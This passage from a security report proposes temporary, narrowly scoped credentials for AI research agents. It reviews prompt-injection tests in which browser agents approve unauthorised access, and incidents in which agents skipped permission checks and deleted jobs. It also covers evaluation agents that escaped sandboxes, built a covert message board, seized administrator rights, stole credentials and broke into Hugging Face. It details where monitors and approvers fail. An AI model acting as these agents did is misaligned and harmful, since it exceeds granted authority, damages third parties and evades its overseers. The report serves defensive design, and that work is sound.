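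The computer system also has to enforce this separation. Many laboratories will build their approval form as a web page, and some researchers will let agents use a browser where the researcher is already signed in. Such an agent could open the form and approve its own request under the researcher's name.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested a close equivalent. He gave browser agents ordinary office tasks on a private test server that treated everything an agent did as coming from its signed-in user. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a page, and text planted on that page led it to approve another company's access to the user's account. In the other, the agent had to finish setup work, and planted text led it to register an outside address to receive the account's billing data. The user's task authorised neither action. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5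 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs that had no defence.

Hossen then instructed the agent to accept only the user's task as authorisation for access and not to trust text on web pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction had cut approvals to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled some content as untrusted. A test that makes an attack easy to recognise can therefore make an instruction look much safer than it is.

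The successful defence was a check in the service itself. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named company to one named account. It refuses any request that isn't on the list. The agents still submitted the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service refused every one. In the 10 runs directly comparable with the instruction test, no attack succeeded. The service also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the task had authorised it.

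In five runs, the user's task named one account but the page asked for access to another, and Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account every time. The exact comparison mattered because a check on the company's name alone would have let these requests through.

These results depend on the service having the right list. Hossen's software could derive the list from only two forms of task and produced an empty one for everything else. He tested two models in two scenarios, and his server did not require a second identity check at the moment of approval, although some real services do. A laboratory controls both its agents and its internal services, so it could take the list from the project's settings and the researcher's experiment plan, which the agent cannot edit.

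A laboratory's approval page should refuse any session that an agent can operate and require the approver to touch a physical security key for each decision. An instruction telling agents never to approve their own requests is still worth including, but Hossen's results suggest that it would often fail.

### What the approver should see

Approvers often see the command an agent wants to run but not what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

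The most useful display for the activation request would describe its consequences: "Runs 600 tests on checkpoint 48,000. Cannot change the checkpoint. At most 5 megabytes can leave." The approver could open the script and the reviewing model's findings from there. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. This display should do so too, because one request may be much harder to undo than another for the same type of operation.

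*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an approver may need information that isn't in the request, so the display should also list the project's other current grants and its recent refusals.

The agent's summary should come last and be clearly marked as the agent's. In 49 of the 53 runs where Hossen's service blocked an attempt to approve access, the agent's final report listed the approval as a next step for its reader. A researcher who followed that advice would have approved the attacker's request.

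The approver also needs more choices than "approve" and "refuse". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. In the example, the security specialist could cut the 90 minutes to 70 or the 600 tests to 100.

People may also be better at judging plans than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of that difference must come from disagreements about how to do the work rather than safety. Still, the difference supports asking the researcher to approve an experiment plan and using rules to handle the small requests that follow from it.

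### When the approver refuses or does not answer

OpenAI's reviewer gives a reason with each refusal, and in internal use Codex then found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. But an agent may also seek the forbidden result another way. If the privacy team refuses access to a user's other conversations, the agent might try to reconstruct them through a search tool. The approver should record whether the refusal applies to the method or the purpose, and share that record with the services that hold the same data.

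Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is attached to the session, it ends the process. A laboratory could use similar limits for access requests, because an agent that keeps asking either has misunderstood its task or is testing the approver.

An unanswered request should never count as approved. If it did, an agent could get access by asking when no one was available to respond. Most requests in the table wait for the usual approver or a backup and lapse after one working day. The agent must then submit a new request, because the facts may have changed. If the reviewing model is unavailable, a person reviews the requests instead, since a technical failure should not remove a check.

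Break-glass access makes sense only when waiting would cause more harm than a mistaken grant, and when people can reverse what the agent does. Suppose an agent is looking after a training run overnight when a fault begins to fill a disk that every team uses, and the on-call engineer does not answer. A break-glass grant could let the agent pause the jobs writing to that disk for 15 minutes, but not cancel them or delete anything.

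The disk's own monitoring system should confirm the fault before the grant takes effect. The system should keep calling the engineer, and a named person should review the grant the next morning. The number of these grants also needs a limit, or they will become as hard to review as the Norwegian hospital's overrides.

Weights and transcripts should have no break-glass (emergency override) route, because nobody can reverse a disclosure and an overnight delay to a research question is rarely an emergency.

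### Testing approvers with planted requests

A laboratory can measure how well its approvers work by planting improper requests among the real ones. The system must not issue a credential when an approver accepts a planted request. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its test by changing only the text that people saw, so no dangerous command could run.

Requests planted to test approvers should resemble plausible mistakes. A planted request might be for access to checkpoint 52,000 when the plan specifies 48,000, to run a script that someone edited after its review, or to repeat an analysis that the agent has already finished. The test also needs legitimate requests of similar difficulty, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every planted one. Staff should know that these tests take place, but not which requests are part of them.

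Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are improper. An approver who catches 60% of the improper requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest will stop 6, miss 4 and block about 20 of the 990 legitimate requests. Only 6 of the 26 refusals are correct, so agents and researchers will soon learn that a refusal is usually a mistake. They need a quick way to appeal, and approvers need to remember that some appeals will be for improper requests.

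Adding a second approver with the same error rates helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. On average, 1.6 improper requests would then get past both, but the number of legitimate requests blocked would rise to about 39. If both approvers make exactly the same mistakes, all 4 improper requests still get through. In Anthropic's test, there was little overlap between what people and the model caught, but that doesn't show which case is closer for access requests. A laboratory should therefore give both approvers the same planted requests and compare which ones each misses.

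A small test gives only a rough estimate of an approver's catch rate. If an approver catches 6 of 10 planted requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. A laboratory would need about 300 planted requests without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that an approver catches at least 99%. A reviewing model can work through that many in an afternoon, but testing the few people who approve access to weights could take years. Planting the requests faster would make improper requests so common that these people would start to expect them.

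A laboratory therefore cannot rely mainly on approvers to protect model weights, and needs limits that hold even when both signers are wrong. If each grant allowed an agent to copy the file, any one of the 4 missed requests could leak the whole model. If each grant limited output to 5 megabytes, all 4 together could release at most 20 megabytes, or 0.002% of a one-terabyte file. That output could still include sensitive results, so requiring two signatures remains worthwhile even if it blocks more legitimate work.

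For the project's transcripts, 4 missed requests would mean 4 more readings of the same 500 de-identified conversations. This would harm privacy, but only to a limited extent as long as the agents cannot send the text outside. The 20 blocked requests matter relatively more here. A single reviewing model with an appeal to the privacy team is a sensible choice, provided the laboratory keeps planting requests and brings in a person if the model's catch rate falls.

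## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing the temporary credential

An approval gives the agent access only once software turns it into a credential, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of a right. Software also has to make sure that the credential later stops working. Suppose two people have approved the example project's activation request to run the 600 tests in list 12 on checkpoint 48,000 with script version 9f2c, for 90 minutes and with at most 5 megabytes of output.

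### From approval to expiry

The agent gives the credential broker an identity document showing that it is agent 7 on the cheating investigation. The broker finds the approval in the laboratory's own records and checks that it belongs to this agent, that nobody has withdrawn it, and that the project is still within its overall limits.

The broker can then give the agent a short-lived credential, or keep the credential and make calls on the agent's behalf. Giving it out is simpler and faster, but the agent may copy the credential into a log, a note or a message to another agent. If the broker keeps it, the agent holds only a reference number that is useless anywhere else. However, every call then passes through one more service, and work stops if that service fails. The added security justifies this drawback for access to a checkpoint, but probably not for small cluster jobs.

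The activation service, which runs the script next to the weights, checks every call against the approved details and counts the output. A call for checkpoint 52,000 fails even though the credential is genuine and has an hour left.

The service refuses further calls after 90 minutes, or sooner if the agent gives up the right. It also has to stop the script, delete temporary files and close open connections. Otherwise, a program that passed the check at minute 89 could keep reading for hours.

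Withdrawing a credential early is harder than letting it expire. The expiry time is part of the credential, so any service with a clock can enforce it, but a service must check with the broker or receive a notice from it to detect a withdrawal. A practical compromise is to issue credentials that last 5 minutes and renew them while the approval stands. The 90-minute grant then uses 18 credentials, and access ends within 5 minutes of the approver withdrawing approval.

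### Giving the agent its first identity

The agent must prove its identity to the broker before it has received any credential. A password placed in the agent's files at startup would provide that proof, but anyone who reads the file can then pose as the agent. If all agents share the password, that person can pose as any of them to the broker.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, removes the need for a starting password. A small identity service runs on each machine, outside the agent's control. When a program requests an identity, this service uses the operating system to identify the calling process and its container. If these details match a register that the laboratory wrote beforehand, the service issues a signed identity document that expires soon and renews automatically. The machine proves its own identity in a similar way, for example with a signed record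 from the cloud provider.

The identity should only allow the agent to ask the broker for a credential. Someone who steals it can then collect only what approvers have already granted to that one agent, and only until the identity expires.

The agent also must not be able to change the facts that the identity service checks. The agents in the example may start small cluster jobs without asking. If the register relied on job labels and an agent could choose them, the agent could label a job as the security team's software and receive that team's identity. The cluster's scheduler should therefore set the label based on who submitted the job. Sub-agents also need separate containers, because the identity service can tell processes apart but not two agents running inside the same process.

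### What each standard adds

Most of the remaining standards extend OAuth, a widely used framework in which an authorization server issues credentials called access tokens and other services accept them. In the example, the broker acts as the authorization server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, publishes the extensions as numbered documents called RFCs.

| Standard | What it adds | In the example |
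|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An identity for a running program | The broker knows that agent 7 is calling |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | A way to trade one token for a narrower one | Agent 7 receives a token for the activation service alone |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Space for the details of a permission | Checkpoint 48,000, script 9f2c, list 12, 5 megabytes |
| Proof of possession (RFC 9449) | A private key that must sign each call | A copied token fails without agent 7's key |
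| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Rules for servers that offer tools to agents | A tool server rejects tokens meant for other services |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways to act for someone else. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the researcher, so the activation service cannot tell that an agent is calling. With delegation, the token names both the researcher and the agent. A laboratory should use delegation, because its logs would otherwise attribute everything the agents do to their researchers.

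A token that lists several operations and several services allows every operation at every service. If an agent needs to read from one service and write to another, the broker should issue two tokens, because a single token would also let the agent write to the first and read from the second. The broker should also make the caller prove its identity before each token exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that came from it, so the broker has to record which tokens descend from each approval so that it can cancel them all together.

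An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as "read-activations", with no room for a checkpoint number or an output limit. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured field for these details. The standard only carries them, so the activation service still has to interpret and enforce them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for when the details are insufficient. This error would give agents the specific refusals they need and a structured way to fix the details.

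An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. Proof of possession ties the token to a private key, which the caller uses to sign a fresh proof for each request. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time and the token, but not the body of the request, where an agent would usually put the checkpoint number. Proof of possession also doesn't protect against a misled agent, which would sign a harmful request with its own key.

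The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, builds its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. Under the July revision, a tool server must verify that each token was issued for that server. The protocol also forbids "token passthrough", in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. If agent 7 used a search tool, for instance, the tool could not reuse the agent's token to open the transcripts. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), added a way for servers to request further permissions partway through the work, the protocol's closest equivalent to just-in-time access.

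These rules govern the connection between an agent and a tool, and leave much of the scheme to the laboratory. The protocol does not cover agent identity, delegation, audit or authorization of individual requests, according to *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a review of the draft by the security vendor Tigera.

The IETF's published standards do not fully cover delegation to agents either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that they contain useful parts but no consistent way for different kinds of token to show that an agent is acting for a person. The proposal is an individual draft from April with no official standing, and it expires on 1 November 2026. A laboratory building a scheme now should therefore choose one format for all its own services and expect to change it later.

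### Four credential designs given the same requests

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (October 2026) tests how much a narrow credential helps once an agent has made a bad decision. Its 128 invented scenarios involve files, calendars, email and payments. In each one, a small language model starts a legitimate task and reads text containing an attacker's instructions. The test records the model's next request and sends it unchanged to the service under each of four credential designs, so any difference in the outcome must come from the credential.

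One of the four designs was a token with no limits on actions or resources. A second listed the permitted actions and resources. The other two had the same limits as the second, but one also required proof of possession and the other used a separate policy program to make the decision.

Across five models, the agents made 2,054 requests that went beyond their task after reading the attacker's text. The broad token let 1,649 of them succeed, and the rest failed for other reasons. None succeeded under the three limited designs, which also did not refuse any permitted requests. With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions were followed by harmful actions, depending on the model.

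The zero is what a working permission check should produce, as the paper acknowledges. The more informative result is that a service with a broad token carried out most of the bad requests. Adding proof of possession or a policy program brought no further benefit in the main test, but that test included no stolen tokens, which proof of possession is meant to protect against. In separate checks, the service rejected a stolen token used without its key.

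The researcher also wrote the correct limits for every scenario by hand. Producing those limits is much of the difficulty in a laboratory, as the trouble with vague research assignments showed. The test did not measure misuse within the permitted limits or whether the agents finished their tasks correctly, and its models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. In a small extension with six tasks from another benchmark, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none with the limited one. However, the agent completed only 5 and 6 of those runs, respectively, so the extension provides little evidence about useful work.

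### A training job that outlives its grant

Suppose an agent receives an 8-hour grant to fine-tune the unreleased model, and the job turns out to need 11 hours. Stopping the job when the grant expires could waste the computing already done. Letting it finish would extend the grant without anyone's approval, and agents would soon learn that they can keep access by running long jobs.

The laboratory can avoid both problems by giving the job its own identity, separate from the agent's. The job may read one dataset, use a fixed number of processors and save its progress in one folder. The agent can watch and cancel the job but cannot change its code. Every 15 minutes, the broker renews the job's credential if the code is unchanged, budget remains and the approval still stands.

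At 8 hours the job saves its state, releases its processors and waits. If an approver grants 3 more hours, the job resumes from its saved state and loses only a few minutes. The agent should ask for the extension as soon as it sees that the job is running late, because an approver who is awake at hour 2 may be asleep by hour 8.

In OAuth, a program can trade a refresh token for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow a token exchange to issue a refresh token when work must continue after the original credential has ended, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, considers refresh tokens particularly important for long-running agents. But an agent that holds a refresh token has something close to standing access. The broker should therefore keep the token, and it should stop working at the end of the approved period. The laboratory should also count the hours a job runs as exposure,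 even if the agent that started it has moved on to something else.

### Rights passed to sub-agents

An agent that divides its work among sub-agents must pass on the limits as well as the task. *MasDrift*, from August 2026, measures how often the limits get lost. Each of its 600 office tasks combines work the user wants with actions the user has reserved for later approval. For example, an agent must draft a referral letter but not send it, although a tool for faxing it is available. The tasks involve no attacks on the agents or misleading text.

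A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. In teams where supervisors divided up the work, the rate was 11.7%. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The supervised teams also completed the most tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the others. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task in its own words.

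A strong lead agent did not prevent this. When GPT-5.6 Sol did all the work in supervised teams, it took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, the rate rose to 24.9%, higher than the 9.4% average for all-Nano teams. Sol had often left out the limit when it passed on the task, but the omission went unnoticed when Sol also did the work, because Sol acted cautiously anyway. A laboratory that saves money by putting an expensive model in charge of cheap ones should therefore test the whole team.

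The benchmark compares two defences. One turns the user's original request into a set of rules, stores them outside the team of agents and checks every call against them. This reduced reserved actions for every combination of models, though it did not eliminate them, and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The other passes the rules from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow but not widen them. This eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that tasks needed, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The lead agents could not foresee what the others would need, so they narrowed the rules too far.

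The test automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a person might have stopped some of the remaining violations. It also included no coding tasks, which make up much of research agents' work. Still, the result shows a weakness in the usual advice that each agent should pass on less authority than it has. That rule is safe, but it can stop the work if each agent has to guess how much less to pass on.

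In the example, the broker can hold the approved request and check sub-agents against it directly. Suppose agent 7 asks a sub-agent to run half the tests but gives it too few of them. The sub-agent can ask the broker for any other test in list 12, because two people approved that list. It cannot get a different checkpoint. The sub-agent's grant ends when agent 7's does.

### Resources that an agent creates

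A permitted action can also produce something with its own rights, such as a cloud machine with an administrator's account attached. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, order and delivery are all correct, so every check on the purchase passes. But the machine arrives with administrator rights and access to outside networks, and none of the checks covers what the agent can now do.

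Their design treats creating a resource and using it as separate decisions. The broker places the new resource in quarantine, where the agent cannot access it. It then queries the provider for the rights the resource actually has and compares them with the task's limits. If the rights are within those limits, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker. If the provider's response is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.

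Zhu and Wang count resources according to who ultimately controls them, so a new account or a new grant does not reset the count. Counting money instead would not work, because an agent could use four aliases to get four free machines when the task allows one, and refunding a purchase does not cancel the password that came with it.

The reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with containers on a real machine, both harmless cases worked and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorization. The researchers specified these cases themselves, so the results show that the rules are consistent, but not that they cover what agents do in practice. The design also depends on providers reporting rights accurately and on every use going through the broker.

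Whenever an agent in the example project fine-tunes the unreleased model, it creates a new version that may lack the original's safeguards. The grant to train that version does not determine who may use it. The training service should quarantine each new version, making it available only to the project's own tests, until someone has checked how it behaves.

### Approvals that go stale before the action

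An approval that was correct when the agent received it can be wrong by the time the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first published in July 2026, collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other 5, something changed after the approval. For example, one product ran a script that someone had rewritten after a person approved it.

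The paper proposes commit-time authorization, which moves the decisive check to the moment when an action takes effect. The service that makes the change must find one complete and current justification for that exact change. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still be true, and any earlier steps it depends on must be complete. The service checks all this and makes the change as one indivisible operation, so nothing can happen between the check and the change.

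The justification has to be complete because a service could otherwise grant access by combining parts of different approvals. Suppose approval A covers script 9f2c and is still in force, while an approver has withdrawn approval B, which covered a newer script. An agent asks to run the newer script. If the service checks only whether the project has an approval in force and whether someone has reviewed the script, it will grant the request, because approval A passes the first check and the review for approval B passes the second, even though no current approval covers the newer script.

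Laboratories usually keep approvals in one system and resources in another, so neither system can make the whole check alone. The paper proposes a single-use reservation, which the approval system issues for one exact change and the resource system uses up when it makes that change. In a test with 300 requests, a service that checked only whether the resource had changed carried out actions whose approval had been withdrawn. Rechecking both systems shortly before acting caught earlier withdrawals but missed those that came just after the check. The reservation blocked the action in both cases and still allowed actions covered by a fresh approval.

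The approval logic added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. However, a reservation that the approval system has already issued can remain valid after a withdrawal until it expires. A very short lifetime reduces this risk but can make legitimate work fail. On a desktop computer with 16 busy workers, almost all reservations expired too soon under a 100-millisecond limit, but almost none did under a one-second limit if the workers were changing different things.

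Telling agents about a withdrawal also helps. In the same 36-run test that showed the value of a status tool, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an unauthorized action 30 times without a notice and never with one. For Gemma, a smaller model, the count fell only from 34 to 10. Agents that were refused often found a permitted alternative. When three of the models lost permission to publish code to the live system, they published it to a separately approved test area in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. These were synthetic tasks, and the protected service's perfect record follows from its design. A notice can also arrive too late, so the check at the service is still necessary.

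This method suits actions that happen at one moment, such as publishing code. When an agent reads activations for 90 minutes, its grant could be withdrawn partway through, so the activation service should repeat the check before each small batch of tests. If an approver withdraws the grant after 200 tests, the remaining 400 do not run, but the agent keeps the results it already has.

### Why a time limit needs other limits

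Expiry limits how long an agent can take data, but the amount also depends on speed. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a laboratory, like some that already restrict outbound traffic, caps each agent at 10 megabytes per second. In a 2-hour grant of 7,200 seconds, one agent can send out

10 MB/s × 7,200 s = 72,000 MB = 72 GB

which is 3.6% of the model. That may seem tolerable for a single mistake, but twenty agents with separate caps could take twenty different parts.

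| Arrangement | Most that can leave in 2 hours | Share of a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at 10 MB per second | 72 GB | 3.6% |
| Twenty agents, each at 10 MB per second | 1.44 TB | 72% |
| Twenty agents sharing 10 MB per second | 72 GB | 3.6% |
| Twenty agents sharing a total of 200 MB | 200 MB | 0.01% |

Twenty agents copying at a combined 200 megabytes per second would need only 47 more minutes to take the rest. They may not need it, because storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the file to 1 terabyte, usually with little loss of quality, and that fits within 1.44 terabytes.

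Expiry does not bring back data that has already left, so the data taken under repeated grants adds up. An agent that received 28 separate 2-hour grants could take the entire model even if every credential expired on time.

Sharing the speed cap among the agents helps, but a cap on total output is much tighter. Agent 7 needs to take out 5 megabytes, which takes half a second at the permitted speed. The speed cap alone would let it take out 14,400 times that amount. If all twenty agents need 5 megabytes each, a project total of 200 megabytes is twice what they need.

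Enforcing the total requires every agent's output to pass through one gateway that keeps a single count. The gateway must subtract each file's size from the allowance before releasing the file. Otherwise, twenty agents sending files at once could all use the same remaining allowance. It should count output from sub-agents and training jobs toward the project that started them, much as Zhu and Wang count resources by who controls them. The laboratory also needs a total for each checkpoint across all projects, and that total should not reset each month, since pieces of the checkpoint that have already left do not expire.

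Output limits protect text much less than they protect weights. The 500 transcripts in the example and most of the project's code would fit easily within 200 megabytes, so the gateway has to inspect the content of what leaves as well as its size.

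## What recent incidents show about standing and temporary access

Three incidents that came to light in 2026 help test the case for just-in-time access. They involved an agent on one of Anthropic's computing clusters, a large group of agents in an OpenAI security evaluation, and a coding agent at Amazon. None of the published accounts describes a just-in-time scheme for these agents, so all judgements here about what such a scheme would have prevented are inferences that the companies have not endorsed.

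### Deleted jobs on a sensitive Anthropic cluster

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which stops Claude Code from asking before it acts. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out about these agents only because of the deletion.

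Anthropic described the case in section 5.2.5 of the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. The details here come from outside summaries of that section, the fullest of which is *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this. The company did not log this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitoring, which checks agents' work after the fact, covered neither the main agent nor the sub-agents.

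A mistake is plausible, because a delete command with too broad a filter is an ordinary programming error. But an agent could also have deleted the same jobs deliberately to free up processors for its own work, and only a record of its commands and reasoning could distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic was also lucky that the damage was easy to notice. People notice when their jobs disappear, but they might never have noticed a sub-agent quietly copying a confidential file.

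The sub-agent could delete the jobs because the account it ran under had permission to delete them. Skipping the permission checks gave it no new rights. If the cluster had let each agent cancel only the jobs it had started, as in the defaults for the example project, the cluster would have refused the command whether or not the checks were on. Narrow scope would therefore probably have prevented the damage. A time limit would not have helped, because deleting jobs takes seconds.

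The sub-agents skipped a check in their own software, and they could have skipped a request step there too. Access controls are much harder to bypass when the cluster requires a credential from a separate broker.

Even then, an approver might have allowed the mistake, because a request to "delete this agent's finished jobs" sounds harmless. The approver would have needed to see which jobs the command would delete and who owned them. Leaving Claude Code's own prompts on might not have been enough either, since Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of them.

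Just-in-time access would more clearly have helped with the missing record. The broker would have recorded what the sub-agent requested, and the cluster could have recorded what the sub-agent deleted. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, recommends that an independent service write a permanent receipt, with the task number and settings, before letting a request through. A laboratory could also have the broker refuse any grant on a sensitive cluster until the agent's commands are reaching the log. The broker would then have refused the first request from the employee's agent, before any sub-agent deleted anything.

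Logging also has to continue when someone turns off a check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another failure from the same Risk Report. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so there was nothing to review. An option that skips permission checks should leave logging on, since investigators are most likely to need the logs from those sessions.

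Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that its offline monitoring does not yet cover all employees, or all usage on clusters with very sensitive resources, though it is working on this.

Where monitoring does apply, it often covers only a sample. Anthropic checks 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal tool-use traffic. At the lower rate, a monitor would have about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing a particular deletion. The new controls block the route these sub-agents took, but an agent with broad standing rights could still make the same mistake, and people might again discover it only through the damage.

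### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI turned off the safeguards in customers' versions and placed the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the evaluation's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and many looked for help outside the sandbox.

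The agents got the software packages they needed from an internal package server, using a credential that many workloads shared. This was a particularly weak form of standing access, because the credential was shared and each agent held it for its entire run. Agents used it to leave files for one another on the server, without breaking into anything, and these files grew into a message board.

Agents working on separate tasks used the board to share tools, files and credentials, so they could build on one another's discoveries. Some of the credentials were for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, later worked with Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI says this work informed its own analysis.

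On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in the package server to gain administrator rights, and created accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable, responders found that the agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new workloads.

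OpenAI restarted its security evaluations on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. They also found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. This is the most direct evidence from the three incidents about removing a standing credential, and it suggests that doing so had little effect. The test was imperfect because the research model had trained while the first message board existed and may have learned to look for such channels.

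Once online, the agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. One dataset contained 14 that allowed changes to those users' accounts. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

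Agents also reached OpenAI's own secrets. On 19 July, a different internal model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server. The key allowed it to create administrator credentials that the server accepted as genuine. Agents then used other credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

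Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without identifying OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity involving the package server's accounts. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only then, a week after the intrusion ended.

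### Where temporary credentials would have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face

An approval step would probably not have kept the agents inside the sandbox. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and an approver should have refused internet access for that purpose. The agents would still have been unable to solve the task and able to reach a server with unknown flaws. They had also learned in training to probe their surroundings, especially when expected tools or internet access failed, so a refusal might well have led them to look for another route.

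A separate credential for each run, limited to downloading packages, would still have helped in June. Agents could not have used it to leave files for one another, and investigators could have traced each request to a run. Such a credential might not have prevented the first takeover, because the flaw turned ordinary credentials into administrator ones. The agents' return on 8 July suggests that better credentials would only have delayed them.

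The package server was supposed to renew ordinary credentials, but it accepted a forged one and returned a genuine administrator credential. A credential broker does similar work and can issue far more powerful rights. If it had a flaw like the server's, an agent could obtain any of those rights without an approver seeing a request. Centralising credentials therefore makes the broker an especially valuable target.

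An agent that has the key used to sign credentials can make a new credential whenever an old one expires, so expiry gives no protection. Agents stole the package server's key on 13 July, and it still worked on 19 July. A laboratory should keep its broker's signing key where no agent workload can read it. It should also replace the key after any suspected break-in, because revoking individual credentials would leave the agent able to make more.

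Expiry would have been most useful for the credentials on the public internet. These belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI could not have controlled them through its own access scheme. If Hugging Face had issued credentials that lasted an hour, most of the exposed ones would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them. That would have removed an easy way in, though the agents might then have looked for another.

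Short-lived credentials would have done less to contain the agents once they were inside Hugging Face. Production credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed its internal configuration, so a one-hour credential would still have worked. The agents also collected temporary credentials from the machines they controlled, and an agent that controls a machine can read each new credential when it arrives.

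Limiting a credential's scope reduced what an agent could reach after a break-in. One GPT-5.6 agent broke into a production worker and obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a single machine and its workload. The system blocked its attempts to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. Another agent that had also broken into a production worker took a much more powerful credential, for the company's cluster management tool, and could list about 54 destinations.

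Likewise, probably no single program needed all 956 of OpenAI's secrets. If each program's credential had given access only to the few secrets that program used, the agents would have had to take over many programs to read as many. Just-in-time access would probably have limited the loss, though agents with administrator rights over a cluster might still have reached many programs.

A record of approved grants could also have exposed the intruders sooner. Agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, and OpenAI's responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July. If administrator rights always require a recorded grant, a simple program can look for accounts without one. A daily check might have flagged the two accounts more than a week earlier, provided that the agents could not edit the record. By 20 July, responders had 22 such accounts to remove.

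### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research sandboxes and, at first, denied these workloads all outbound access. It locked away the research model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It is rebuilding its research environment so that a single failure cannot open a route to the internet. Untrusted code has to run in isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster.

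High-risk workloads are no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific workflows. Other research workloads may use that service case by case, which is the part of the plan closest to access on request. OpenAI says least privilege is as vital as ever, but its list of changes does not include a system for agents to request temporary credentials. The emphasis on isolation makes sense because the agents escaped through software flaws that a temporary credential system would not have fixed.

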